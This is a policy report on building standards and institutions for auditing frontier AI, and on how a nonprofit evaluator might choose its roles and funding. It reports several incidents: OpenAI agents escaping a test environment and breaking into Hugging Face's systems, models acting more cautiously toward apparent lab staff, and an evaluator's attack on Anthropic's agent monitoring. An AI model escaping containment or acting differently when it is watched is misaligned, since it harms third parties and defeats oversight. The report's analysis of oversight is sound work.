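# Standards and institutions for AI auditing: what a nonprofit evaluation body can do

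## What an AI audit is and who does what in an auditing industry

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by a qualified outside party. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. The idea comes from older industries. Accountants audit the books of listed companies, laboratories test electrical goods before shops stock them, and government inspectors work on site at banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses.

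Most current interest in AI auditing concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the best current performance, and the developers that train or substantially extend them. These developers make many claims about the safety and security of their models, but the hospitals, insurers and governments that rely on those claims mostly cannot check them. During 2026, the heads of several large developers promised to allow outside inspections, and an Illinois law now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The field still has no settled standard for such audits, no established profession to carry them out and no body that checks the auditors. Nonprofits already do much of the outside testing, so a nonprofit or think tank can plausibly help create them.

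### One claim, five terms

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon. An *assessment* is any examination of that claim, the model or the company, from an afternoon questioning the public chatbot to several months inside the developer's offices. The narrower terms below largely follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose lead author runs AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing.

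*Evaluation* means measuring or analysing what an AI system, or the organisation running it, does or can do. An evaluator might ask the model expert questions about pathogens, preferably using a version without its usual safeguards, because refusals hide the extent of the model's knowledge. Or the evaluator might give novices a planning task, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. Both methods produce measurements, but measurements alone do not establish whether the developer's claim is true.

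*Verification* is the attempt to determine whether a developer's claim about its model is true. The verifier checks whether the developer ran the tests it cites, whether it ran them on the version it released, and whether the results show that the model cannot do something or only that it did not do it in those tests. The claim can be false even when every score is accurate, for instance if the developer tested the model with its filters on but sells some customers a version with fewer filters.

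Auditors often accept one part of a developer's safety claim and doubt another. In August 2026 the developer Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the relevant part in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes centering outside evaluation on trying to verify or falsify developers' safety claims.

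An *audit* needs a qualified outside party, criteria stated in advance and a conclusion, in addition to a checked claim. The criteria matter because a developer can make claims too trivial to be worth checking, such as Brundage and colleagues' example of a company saying it thought about safety before releasing a system. So an auditor of the weapon claim would also ask whether the developer followed its own safety policy, the applicable law and the better practice of its industry. Brundage and colleagues also require deep and secure access to non-public information, which excludes much of what people loosely call an AI audit.

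*Assurance* is the justified confidence that an audit gives people who took no part in it, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. The same proposal sets out four grades of assurance, called AI Assurance Levels.

Developers do not distinguish between these terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or provide additional evidence for them. Confirming a claim is verification, but providing additional evidence may mean running only one extra test. A reader told only that "third parties assessed" the weapon claim therefore cannot tell whether they verified it.

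### Six jobs

Even after a perfect audit of the weapon claim, the hospital would want to know who wrote the criteria, who says that this auditor is competent, and whether anybody would notice if the auditor had been careless. Mature industries assign these questions to different bodies.

Safety testing for an electric kettle shows how an auditing industry divides its work. A standard-setter specifies what a safe kettle must withstand, and a laboratory tests the kettle against that standard. A certifier, often the same firm as the laboratory, then states that the kettle passed. One such statement, the UL mark, appears on 22 billion products a year. An accreditation body examines the laboratory and recognises it as competent. Retailers, insurers and buyers rely on the result without repeating the work.

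In financial auditing, someone also has to check the auditors, because outsiders cannot see the judgment behind an audit opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002, inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies and can discipline them. AI auditing has no comparable body. The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, a set of minimum terms for third-party evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations.

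| Job | US financial auditing | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Financial Accounting Standards Board (company accounts); PCAOB (audits of listed companies) | No settled standard; AEF-1, the EU's code of practice and developers' own policies cover parts |
| Auditing | Private accounting firms | A few specialist organisations, mostly nonprofits; government institutes in the US and UK |
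| Certifying | The auditor, through a signed opinion on the accounts | Nobody for frontier safety; ordinary IT security certificates exist |
| Accrediting | State boards license accountants; PCAOB registers firms | Nobody |
| Inspecting auditors | PCAOB | Nobody |
| Relying on the result | Investors and lenders | Customers, investors, insurers, governments, the public |

AEF-1 covers less of the top row than its name suggests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that AEF-1 sets conditions for access to systems, data and documentation but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

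Aircraft certification in the US shows why these jobs should be kept apart. The Federal Aviation Administration gradually delegated certification to manufacturers, until Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts of its own 737 MAX. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of the Boeing employees who formally represented the regulator's interests perceived undue pressure from management. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

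Proposals differ on who should fill the empty rows. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to keep up with the technology, while private auditors without oversight would gradually come to treat audits as a formality. They propose that policymakers create a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to inspect auditors, and that the evaluation field handle accreditation itself. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a larger role for the state, in which governments would license private regulators, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and require developers to submit to them.

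### Practice in December 2025

Brundage and colleagues surveyed third-party assessment of frontier AI as of December 2025 along seven dimensions: reporting, access, rigor, standardization, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale together with independence. They concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Many of them work for evaluation organisations, which gives them knowledge nobody else has but also an interest in concluding that more auditing is needed. Where they lacked published sources, they relied on their own experience. The details they report are still specific enough to be useful.

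Developers reported little about outside evaluations. They describe a new model and its risks in a document called a system card. Some cards named the outside evaluators and others mentioned them only in general terms, usually with little about their methods. Google DeepMind frequently referred to outside assessment without saying who had done it. Most evaluators had black-box access, meaning they could send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. Government institutes in the US and UK had tried to examine models more deeply, for example by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Access before a model's launch rarely began more than a few weeks ahead.

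Short deadlines made assessments less rigorous. They seldom lasted longer than a few weeks and sometimes took only days, and evaluators had a fraction of the staff and computing power of the developers' own safety teams. This is a serious weakness for the weapon claim, since the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. Testers who fail to extract dangerous help in four days learn little about what a determined person could extract in a year. Standardization had also barely begun. Developers and evaluators negotiated confidential contracts one at a time, and evaluators disagreed about what counted as a dangerous capability, so nobody could safely compare one result with another.

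There was almost no continuous monitoring, and developers often changed a model after an assessment without inviting the assessors back. Evaluators tested models but mostly did not assess the companies that built them, and there was no known outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Participation was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. The specialised workforce was probably a few hundred people. Independence was weak because an evaluator who embarrassed a developer risked losing access to its next model.

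### What changed by autumn 2026

Access changed the most, with the introduction of embedded assessments, in which evaluators work in a developer's offices with roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

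The OpenAI investigation was the only outside inquiry into the incident. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers had six days to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. They had so much material to review that they had to give substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues call often unreliable.

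Even so, the incident strengthened the case for auditing from inside the developer. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but its point about timing holds regardless.

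In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman each promised evaluators employee-like access. METR had begun to receive it from Anthropic by mid-October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and the planned investigations but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

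In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

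The scope of audits widened from models to the inner workings of companies, and at Anthropic one-off assessments began to give way to a standing arrangement. Standardization progressed much less. In April, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little consensus on the protocols or scope of outside assessments, or on how to disclose and act on results. In September, more than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that points to early adoption of AEF-1 and says that far more work is necessary. Auditors' independence still depends on the developer's consent.

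The research literature offers little in the way of a ready-made standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) is a scoping review, a survey that maps what a literature contains. It covers system integration audits, which look past the model to how its components, its users and neighbouring systems work together. Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. About two-thirds of those conceptualised or proposed an audit rather than applying an existing method. Over half specified no explicit auditor role. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and the 58 documents together listed 33 different qualities to assess. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, so in many cases the people who built a system also examined it.

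Davis and colleagues compared this work with aerospace, where auditors must be independent, follow a standard and test whole systems. The documents met only the last requirement, which was a condition for including them in the review. They conclude that these "audits" look more like evaluations. Their search covered mainly academic databases and ended in November 2024, before any embedded assessment. Healthcare was the largest field of application, at 34.5% of the documents, while general-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems together made up only 29.3%. The review is therefore good evidence of how loosely researchers use the word "audit", but it provides almost no evidence about the quality of work by METR or Apollo.

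### Publication and false comfort

Publishing more cannot replace most of this auditing, as the weapon claim shows. The best evidence for that claim is a set of dangerous questions with the most helpful answers testers could extract, and publishing it would give a novice the help that the developer says is unavailable. Other evidence, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gives both reasons for sharing material with evaluators that it will not release publicly. Brundage and colleagues add that much of the evidence takes an expert to interpret, and that a company choosing what to disclose is still assessing itself. An auditor can read all the evidence and tell the public whether the published part represents it fairly. In 2025, METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and commented publicly on whether the redactions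 were reasonable.

Publication is still useful to auditors because it gives them specific statements to test. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims were often too vague to verify. The AI Evaluator Forum letter treats embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency.

Important evidence can still remain confidential after an audit. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR about the evidence they cannot see. In an audit of this kind, the public relies on the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the auditor is trustworthy.

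One worry is that a weak audit is worse than none because it reassures people who would otherwise have stayed careful. Finance has long had this problem. The public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less and have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, so offering it as a check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Academic critics share some of these concerns. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls giving auditors desks inside the company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A model's behaviour may also mislead an honest auditor. Krywko reports that Transluce,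 a nonprofit laboratory, varied the user's identity and found frontier models somewhat more cautious when the user was presented as an employee of an AI lab. The effect was small on average, but a weapons-related test depends on the model responding to the tester as it would to anyone else.

The charge that METR is too close to AI companies has some basis, since METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees. But METR also reported the vulnerabilities it found in March and published its doubt about Anthropic's warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would not have been eager to do. Gyges is right about authority. A listed company can change its auditor but must have one, whereas Anthropic let METR in by choice and could end the arrangement.

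## Choosing the nonprofit's role and its funding

A new nonprofit cannot give itself the authority that METR lacks at Anthropic, because only governments and, to some extent, large customers can make a developer submit to an audit. The nonprofit can still choose its own work, and it should do so early because some kinds of work rule out others later. For example, if it depends on audit fees from developers for three years, few people will trust it to discipline rival auditors.

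### Six roles and their conflicts

| Role | What it needs | Where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Research and advocacy | Modest money; staff who understand both AI and policy | With auditing, if the nonprofit campaigns for laws that would bring it customers |
| Writing standards | Technical knowledge; drafters from several sides; years of upkeep | With auditing, or selling advice, on the same standard |
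| Convening | Little money; the trust of organisations that compete with each other | With overseeing those organisations |
| Auditing | Costly specialists and computing power; secure handling of secrets; the developer's consent or a law | With overseeing or accrediting other auditors, and with selling the auditee tools or advice |
| Training and certifying auditors | A standard to teach; examiners; employers or regulators who care about the certificate | With auditing, because the nonprofit would decide who may compete with it |
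| Overseeing auditors | Access to auditors' files; legal power to punish; income that auditors cannot cut off | With nearly everything else, above all auditing |

The first conflict of interest a new organisation usually faces is between writing standards and auditing against them. An auditor that writes its own criteria can leave out whatever it is bad at testing. If a system passes the audit and later causes harm, the auditor also has a reason to defend the criteria.

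Evaluators of ordinary business AI already help set the standards they test against. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that "a hundred percent of the time" she helps the client define what a good result is. She has little choice, since most of the products she tests have no standard. But this means the client helps set the standard its own product must meet.

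There is still a decent argument for combining the roles at the start, because people who have never examined a developer are likely to write requirements that no developer can meet, or that any developer can meet easily. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from Oxford, notes that the line between developing evaluations and conducting them is sometimes blurred. METR openly combines the roles. Its *Careers* page lists contributions to AEF-1 and to STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations, alongside its own assessments.

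Overseeing auditors is harder to combine with other roles. Without a statute like the PCAOB's, a nonprofit also sees only the files that auditors agree to show it. Some proposals would still combine several of these functions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to provide accreditation, funding and independence. Such a body could remove a large conflict of interest by taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. It would also create a smaller one, because withdrawing an evaluator's accreditation would mean admitting that the clearinghouse had funded bad work.

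### What five nonprofits chose

AVERI chose research, advocacy and the design of audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, its founder, Brundage, calls it a think tank that is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", though he also announced plans for pilots. In one pilot, in August 2026, AVERI tested Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It gave Google a confidential report and published no score. Google DeepMind (2026) presented the exercise as a way to prevent models from seeing test questions in advance. This was an evaluation rather than an audit, because AVERI measured one model's answers and gave the public no conclusion about Google's safety claims.

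AVERI still does not perform audits, but that position may become harder to hold. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that requires annual audits. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* then reported that developers might turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum for those audits, and named METR, Transluce and AVERI. If AVERI accepted the work, it would earn money from a law it had promoted. Brundage also expects AVERI to do some of what the PCAOB does, using "soft pressure" instead of legal powers, and AVERI could not credibly press other auditors to do better if it performed audits itself.

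METR gradually chose to become an assessor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces an early statement in which METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that its top priority was the science of evaluation. It now investigates incidents and reviews developers' own risk reports. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that METR also assess three things inside companies: signs of misalignment, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

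The same page indicates how much this role depends on developers' consent. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists, 12 were done in partnership with a developer, and the other three concern models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which anyone can download. METR also had to develop a system for keeping secrets. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation.

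Refusing payment from companies removes only part of their influence on an evaluator, because the evaluator still depends on their consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies influenced the project, though METR stands by its conclusions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases dropped an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. I doubt many commercial auditors would volunteer this much about their own work.

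Transluce is a research laboratory that builds software for monitoring AI agents and testing how models behave. It has also acted as a convener, presenting the public launch of the AI Evaluator Forum and the forum's first standard. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* mentions that developers have used its systems to align frontier models such as Claude 4. If Transluce audited one of those models, it would be in the awkward position of partly checking the results of its own tools.

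Fathom chose advocacy as its role, and it campaigns for the licensed private verifiers known as IVOs. Its *Partnerships* page lists two firms that audit AI systems, BABL AI and Eticas, and an AI insurance business, Armilla. All three could gain customers from the laws Fathom wants, so they are not neutral advisers on how strict a licence should be. They do not pay for the campaign, because Fathom takes no donations from corporations.

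ForHumanity, which Ryan Carrier founded in 2016, writes audit schemes. These are long lists of criteria that turn laws such as the EU's data protection regulation into things an auditor can check. Volunteers do much of the drafting. ForHumanity also trains and certifies people to use the schemes, but leaves the audits to others. It makes sense for the same body to write the schemes and teach them, because the people who wrote a criterion know what it was for. However, any scheme-writer that earns money from courses or licences has a financial reason to keep adding criteria. ForHumanity's schemes cover AI systems of all kinds, such as hiring software, so they would need a lot of new material before anyone could use them to audit a frontier developer.

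### The price of a staff-year

AVERI's launch figures give a rough idea of what this work costs. It had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which was to cover 14 staff and two years of operations (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The full $13 million comes to about $464,000 per staff-year.

This figure has to cover benefits, legal advice, computing and pilots as well as salaries. It also assumes that all 14 people start on the first day, but Brundage named only seven at launch, including himself. If AVERI grew steadily from seven to 14 people over the two years, the same money would pay for 21 staff-years at about $619,000 each. At the lower rate, the $7.5 million in hand would pay for 14 people for about 14 months, or seven people for a little over two years.

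Competition for staff explains much of the price. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR must hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, and that rising pay at those developers limits its recruiting. METR now offers base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies.

METR's three-week embedded assessment at Anthropic took one employee and would have cost about $27,000 in staff time at AVERI's lower rate. A single assessment is cheap, but keeping a team that can do one at short notice is expensive. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest $2 billion over five years, which would pay for roughly 860 people over that period at the same rate if all of it went on staff. A nonprofit that lives on donations cannot match that volume of auditing, but it can afford the five or ten people needed to draft a good standard.

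### Donors with a stake

AVERI's donors at launch included the philanthropic funders Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving, several individuals, Fathom, and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products. No donor provided a majority of the money, but one could have provided nearly half, and the launch announcement gave no amounts. A nonprofit can disclose more. Epoch AI's *Our funding* page lists the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

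Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company both have something to gain. AVERI's research could help or hurt Fathom's case for licensing. The AI Underwriting Company writes its own standards, and Brundage told Kahn that the company donated because it sees auditing as a valuable way to check compliance with them. Staff from both organizations and from UL Solutions, a large testing company, are among Brundage's co-authors on AVERI's founding paper.

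I think this funding is less worrying than money from developers, because an insurer loses money when an audit misses a danger. These donors want more auditing, but it isn't obvious that they want it to be lenient. The founding paper recommended a body modelled on the PCAOB rather than simply adopting Fathom's plan. A more realistic danger is that AVERI will be slow to criticise a weak standard from the AI Underwriting Company, or to say that some use of AI needs no audit.

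AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It accepts donations from their other employees, and credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. METR cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, any employees of frontier companies, but it also uses free model access, which it calls "significant free tokens". Its policy used to be less strict. Barnes once described METR as open to gifts from such employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

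The tighter rule makes sense because many of these employees own shares in their company, so a damaging assessment could reduce the wealth of the people paying for it. Free credits are a milder problem if the nonprofit could afford to buy the same usage. Access to unreleased models is different because a nonprofit cannot buy it.

Other nonprofits limit corporate funding differently. FAR.AI, a research organisation, charges developers market rates where practical and caps revenue from them at 10% of its total, according to *We are committed to transparency*. The Partnership on AI, a convener that technology companies helped to establish, accepts corporate money only as gifts with no assigned purpose, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. This prevents a company from paying for a particular project, but the recipient may still worry about losing next year's gift.

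Philanthropic funding has its own weaknesses. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. The same few funders backed the outside evaluators more often than chance would predict, and in some cases those funders were developers whose models the evaluators helped to test. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient.

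Philanthropic funding may also become less independent of the industry. Coefficient Giving gave about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate OpenAI's escaped agents. That money came mostly from a Facebook fortune, but TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the next wave of donations depends on shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares fell sharply, perhaps after an accident, budgets for outside scrutiny would shrink just as demand for it rose. Most of these donors have not given yet, so this is a forecast, but a nonprofit could reasonably prepare by keeping a year's costs in reserve.

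### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a much older organisation, has already tried combining insurers' money, standards and testing. In 1893 the Chicago World's Fair filled its buildings with electric lights, and fire insurers worried about the wiring. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, came to Chicago to inspect it. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory there with money from insurers' associations, and in 1901 it became UL.

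UL soon did most of the jobs in a safety regime. It published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. It tested products against its standards, let manufacturers label the ones that passed, and sent inspectors to factories to check that later batches matched the samples it had tested. Combining these jobs helped UL improve its standards, because its engineers saw how products failed. The insurers also paid for the fires that bad products caused, so they wanted tests that would catch them.

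Over its first few decades, UL moved from insurers' subsidies to fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. The fees let it grow without seeking donations, but they made the manufacturers its customers. They also complicated its legal status. In *Underwriters' Laboratories v. Commissioner* (1943), a federal appeals court held that UL did not qualify for the tax exemption it claimed. Congress added "testing for public safety" to the list of exempt purposes in 1954, but donors to organisations exempt on that ground alone cannot deduct their gifts. A nonprofit that hopes to rely on donations should therefore consult a tax lawyer before making testing its main activity.

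UL's position also became hard for competitors to challenge. Federal workplace rules from the 1970s required some equipment to be approved by UL or one other named laboratory. A smaller competitor, MET Laboratories, went to court, and in 1988 the government opened the work to any laboratory it recognised as competent. Rival laboratories now test products against standards UL wrote.

UL's record includes failures. In 1980 Reliance Electric, which had recently acquired the circuit-breaker maker Federal Pacific Electric, disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained UL listings through deceptive practices. The case shows that a trusted mark can stay on a product for years without sound evidence behind it. Fees do not explain the deception, since a manufacturer can also cheat a laboratory that charges nothing.

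UL separated its roles only in the 21st century. In 2012 it moved testing and certification into a for-profit company that its nonprofit parent owned. That company has been called UL Solutions since 2022, while two nonprofits, UL Standards & Engagement and UL Research Institutes, write standards and do research. When UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024, UL Standards & Engagement sold about $946 million of its shares but kept control of the company.

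Different people now write the standards and run the tests, but the standards body still gains financially when manufacturers pay for more testing. I read the history as mild support for combining the two roles at the start and strong support for setting a date to separate them. Combining them early on let UL produce standards that people still use, but separating them took more than a century, by which time the testing business was worth billions of dollars. AI auditors also lack the feedback that kept the early UL honest. Fires were frequent and insurers could count them, while the worst AI accidents are rare and may never produce a record of claims.

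### Which roles to take, and when

A nonprofit starting in late 2026 could work through the choice as follows.

1. Write the funding rules before the first large donation arrives. Publish each donor's name and amount, refuse cash from developers and from the audit firms the nonprofit may later judge, and count free model credits at list price. If losing one donor would close the organisation within a year, find a second before hiring.
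2. Start with research and a draft standard, which need little access and no legal authority. Five people would cost about $2.3 million a year at AVERI's rate. If the AI Evaluator Forum or another group is already drafting the same thing, join it, because a rival standard mostly gives developers a choice of which to ignore.
3. Convene others only as far as the draft requires, and give them votes on it. Otherwise the standard will remain one organisation's opinion.
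4. Run a few unpaid pilots to find out which requirements work. Announce in advance how many there will be and when they end.
5. Before accepting any paid audit, choose between auditing and standard-setting. A nonprofit that wants to audit should transfer the standard to an organisation it does not control. One that wants to keep the standard should leave audits to others.
6. Teach auditors once the standard has survived some pilots. When people's jobs begin to depend on the certificate, hand the examination to a separate board, so that the seller of the course does not decide who passes.
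7. Design the oversight body and argue for it, but let a legislature create it. A nonprofit that hopes to become that body itself should give up auditing, and income from auditors, well beforehand.

Incompatible roles are usually visible in small decisions before they cause a scandal. The clearest sign is that the same employee drafts a requirement and later decides whether a developer has met it. Another is a budget that would shrink if the standard became shorter or if fewer companies needed audits. A nonprofit should also worry if it campaigns for a law that would make it one of very few qualified auditors, or if complaints about its audits go to the manager who sold them.

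Outsiders can't easily tell when a nonprofit has softened its wording to satisfy a developer or donor. The nonprofit can keep a record of every criticism it removed from a draft after one of them objected, with the reason, and have its board read the record once a year. If it removed most of them to protect its relationship with a developer rather than because of the evidence, it should stop assessing that developer or stop depending on it.

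## Setting minimum terms for access, independence and publication

A developer can limit an evaluator's findings in advance through the contract, so it seldom has to ask for softer wording later. The contract sets when the evaluator sees the model, which version it sees, which questions it may pursue and what it may publish. Developers and evaluators still negotiate these terms case by case. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR in negotiating the agreements for METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covered models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. A smaller evaluator may have nobody to handle such a negotiation.

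The inquiry into OpenAI's escaped agents worked under agreed terms that set its time, questions and redactions. Even if everyone involved was honest and competent, the public could learn only what those terms allowed.

A nonprofit should try to standardise contract terms before tests. Evaluators may disagree for years about what counts as a dangerous capability, but they can agree now that nobody's fee should depend on the result. Shared terms also help evaluators, who have less bargaining power than developers. A developer that objects to one evaluator's limits on redaction can look for a more accommodating evaluator, but if every credible evaluator demands the same limits, the developer has to accept them or go without a credible evaluation. Shared terms are easier to agree on while the field consists of a few specialist organisations than they will be once large consulting firms are competing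 for the work.

The main drawback of minimum terms is that they easily become the most a developer will offer, because its lawyers have little reason to go beyond what the standard requires. The drafters should therefore set a date for raising the minimum.

### AEF-1 in practice

Members of the AI Evaluator Forum wrote AEF-1. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, co-developed the standard and has adopted it, and METR also contributed. Transluce's announcement of the forum's launch listed eight speakers, from evaluation organisations, universities and the think tank RAND, plus a former acting head of the US government's AI testing centre. None represented a frontier developer. Evaluators chose these terms for themselves, so the terms bind a developer only if an evaluator gets them into a contract.

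In 2026 SecureBio published its principles for assessing models, which take five headings from AEF-1 and explain how SecureBio meets each one. The details are SecureBio's own, and another adopter could meet the same heading differently.

SecureBio tests versions of a model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, including its tools and safeguards. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. The developer can refuse these requests, so SecureBio discloses which versions it had and states in its public report if the access was inadequate.

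**Conflicts of interest.** SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, does not let developers control its work, and discloses its funding and other relevant conflicts. This prevents developers from paying for a favourable result, but an evaluator on a fixed fee may still be influenced by the hope of another contract.

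SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. The developer sees each report before publication so that it can point out confidential business information.

**Methods and results.** A public report has to explain which tests SecureBio ran, which tools and settings it used, and how long it had access. SecureBio also has to disclose any limits on time or access that probably affected its judgment of the risk.

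**Redaction.** SecureBio withholds material that would be dangerous to publish or that is protected intellectual property. Developers may not remove results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

The redaction rule works well for easy cases but is harder to apply when a finding is both unfavourable to the developer and dangerous to publish. For example, if an evaluator discovers that one kind of prompt reliably defeats a safeguard and the developer removes that finding, outsiders cannot tell why. The duty to tell readers whether a redaction matters is therefore more useful than the ban on redacting for bad motives, since an evaluator can fulfil it without guessing the developer's motive.

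Companies can also apply confidentiality labels too broadly. In February 2026 METR reviewed five redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR thought the labels appropriate overall, but noted that one of the four passages was only commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. The imprecise label was harmless, but readers know about it only because METR could see the full text and comment on it.

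Publication is the weakest part of SecureBio's version. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's where it considers disclosure appropriate, which protects its findings from being quoted out of context. But most of its promises to disclose funding, access and redactions apply only to public reports. If SecureBio decides that a public report isn't appropriate, the public may learn none of these things. A short public notice after every assessment, stating who tested what and who paid, would provide most of the missing information with very little effort.

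SecureBio also protects the tests themselves. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's performance on them with its performance on shared questions. It puts canary strings (unique sequences of characters) in its test files to help detect leaks. Developers receive summary scores rather than answers and may not train on any of the material. Otherwise, a developer could improve its next score by teaching the model the test. SecureBio publishes corrections and can decline an evaluation if the protections against misuse are inadequate.

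No outside body checks whether adopters follow AEF-1. SecureBio declares its own compliance and has promised a time-stamped log of changes to its principles, which would at least reveal any unannounced weakening. A nonprofit could do a first check without anybody's permission, because most of the practices in AEF-1 should be visible in published reports. It could read every report by an adopter, note missing disclosures, and publish the results each year.

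### How much the evaluator can see

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers follow the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means. In January 2026 researchers proposed three levels of access to fill the gap. They considered access to the model, information about it and the time available separately, since a developer can provide a lot of one and little of another.

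| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can learn about a claim that the model cannot help build a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers; minimal information about the model | Whether the prompts it tried produced dangerous help |
| Grey-box | A partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning; substantial information | Whether the model recognised the test or may have held back |
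| White-box | The weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model; comprehensive information | Whether further training would remove the refusals, and what somebody who stole the model could do with it |

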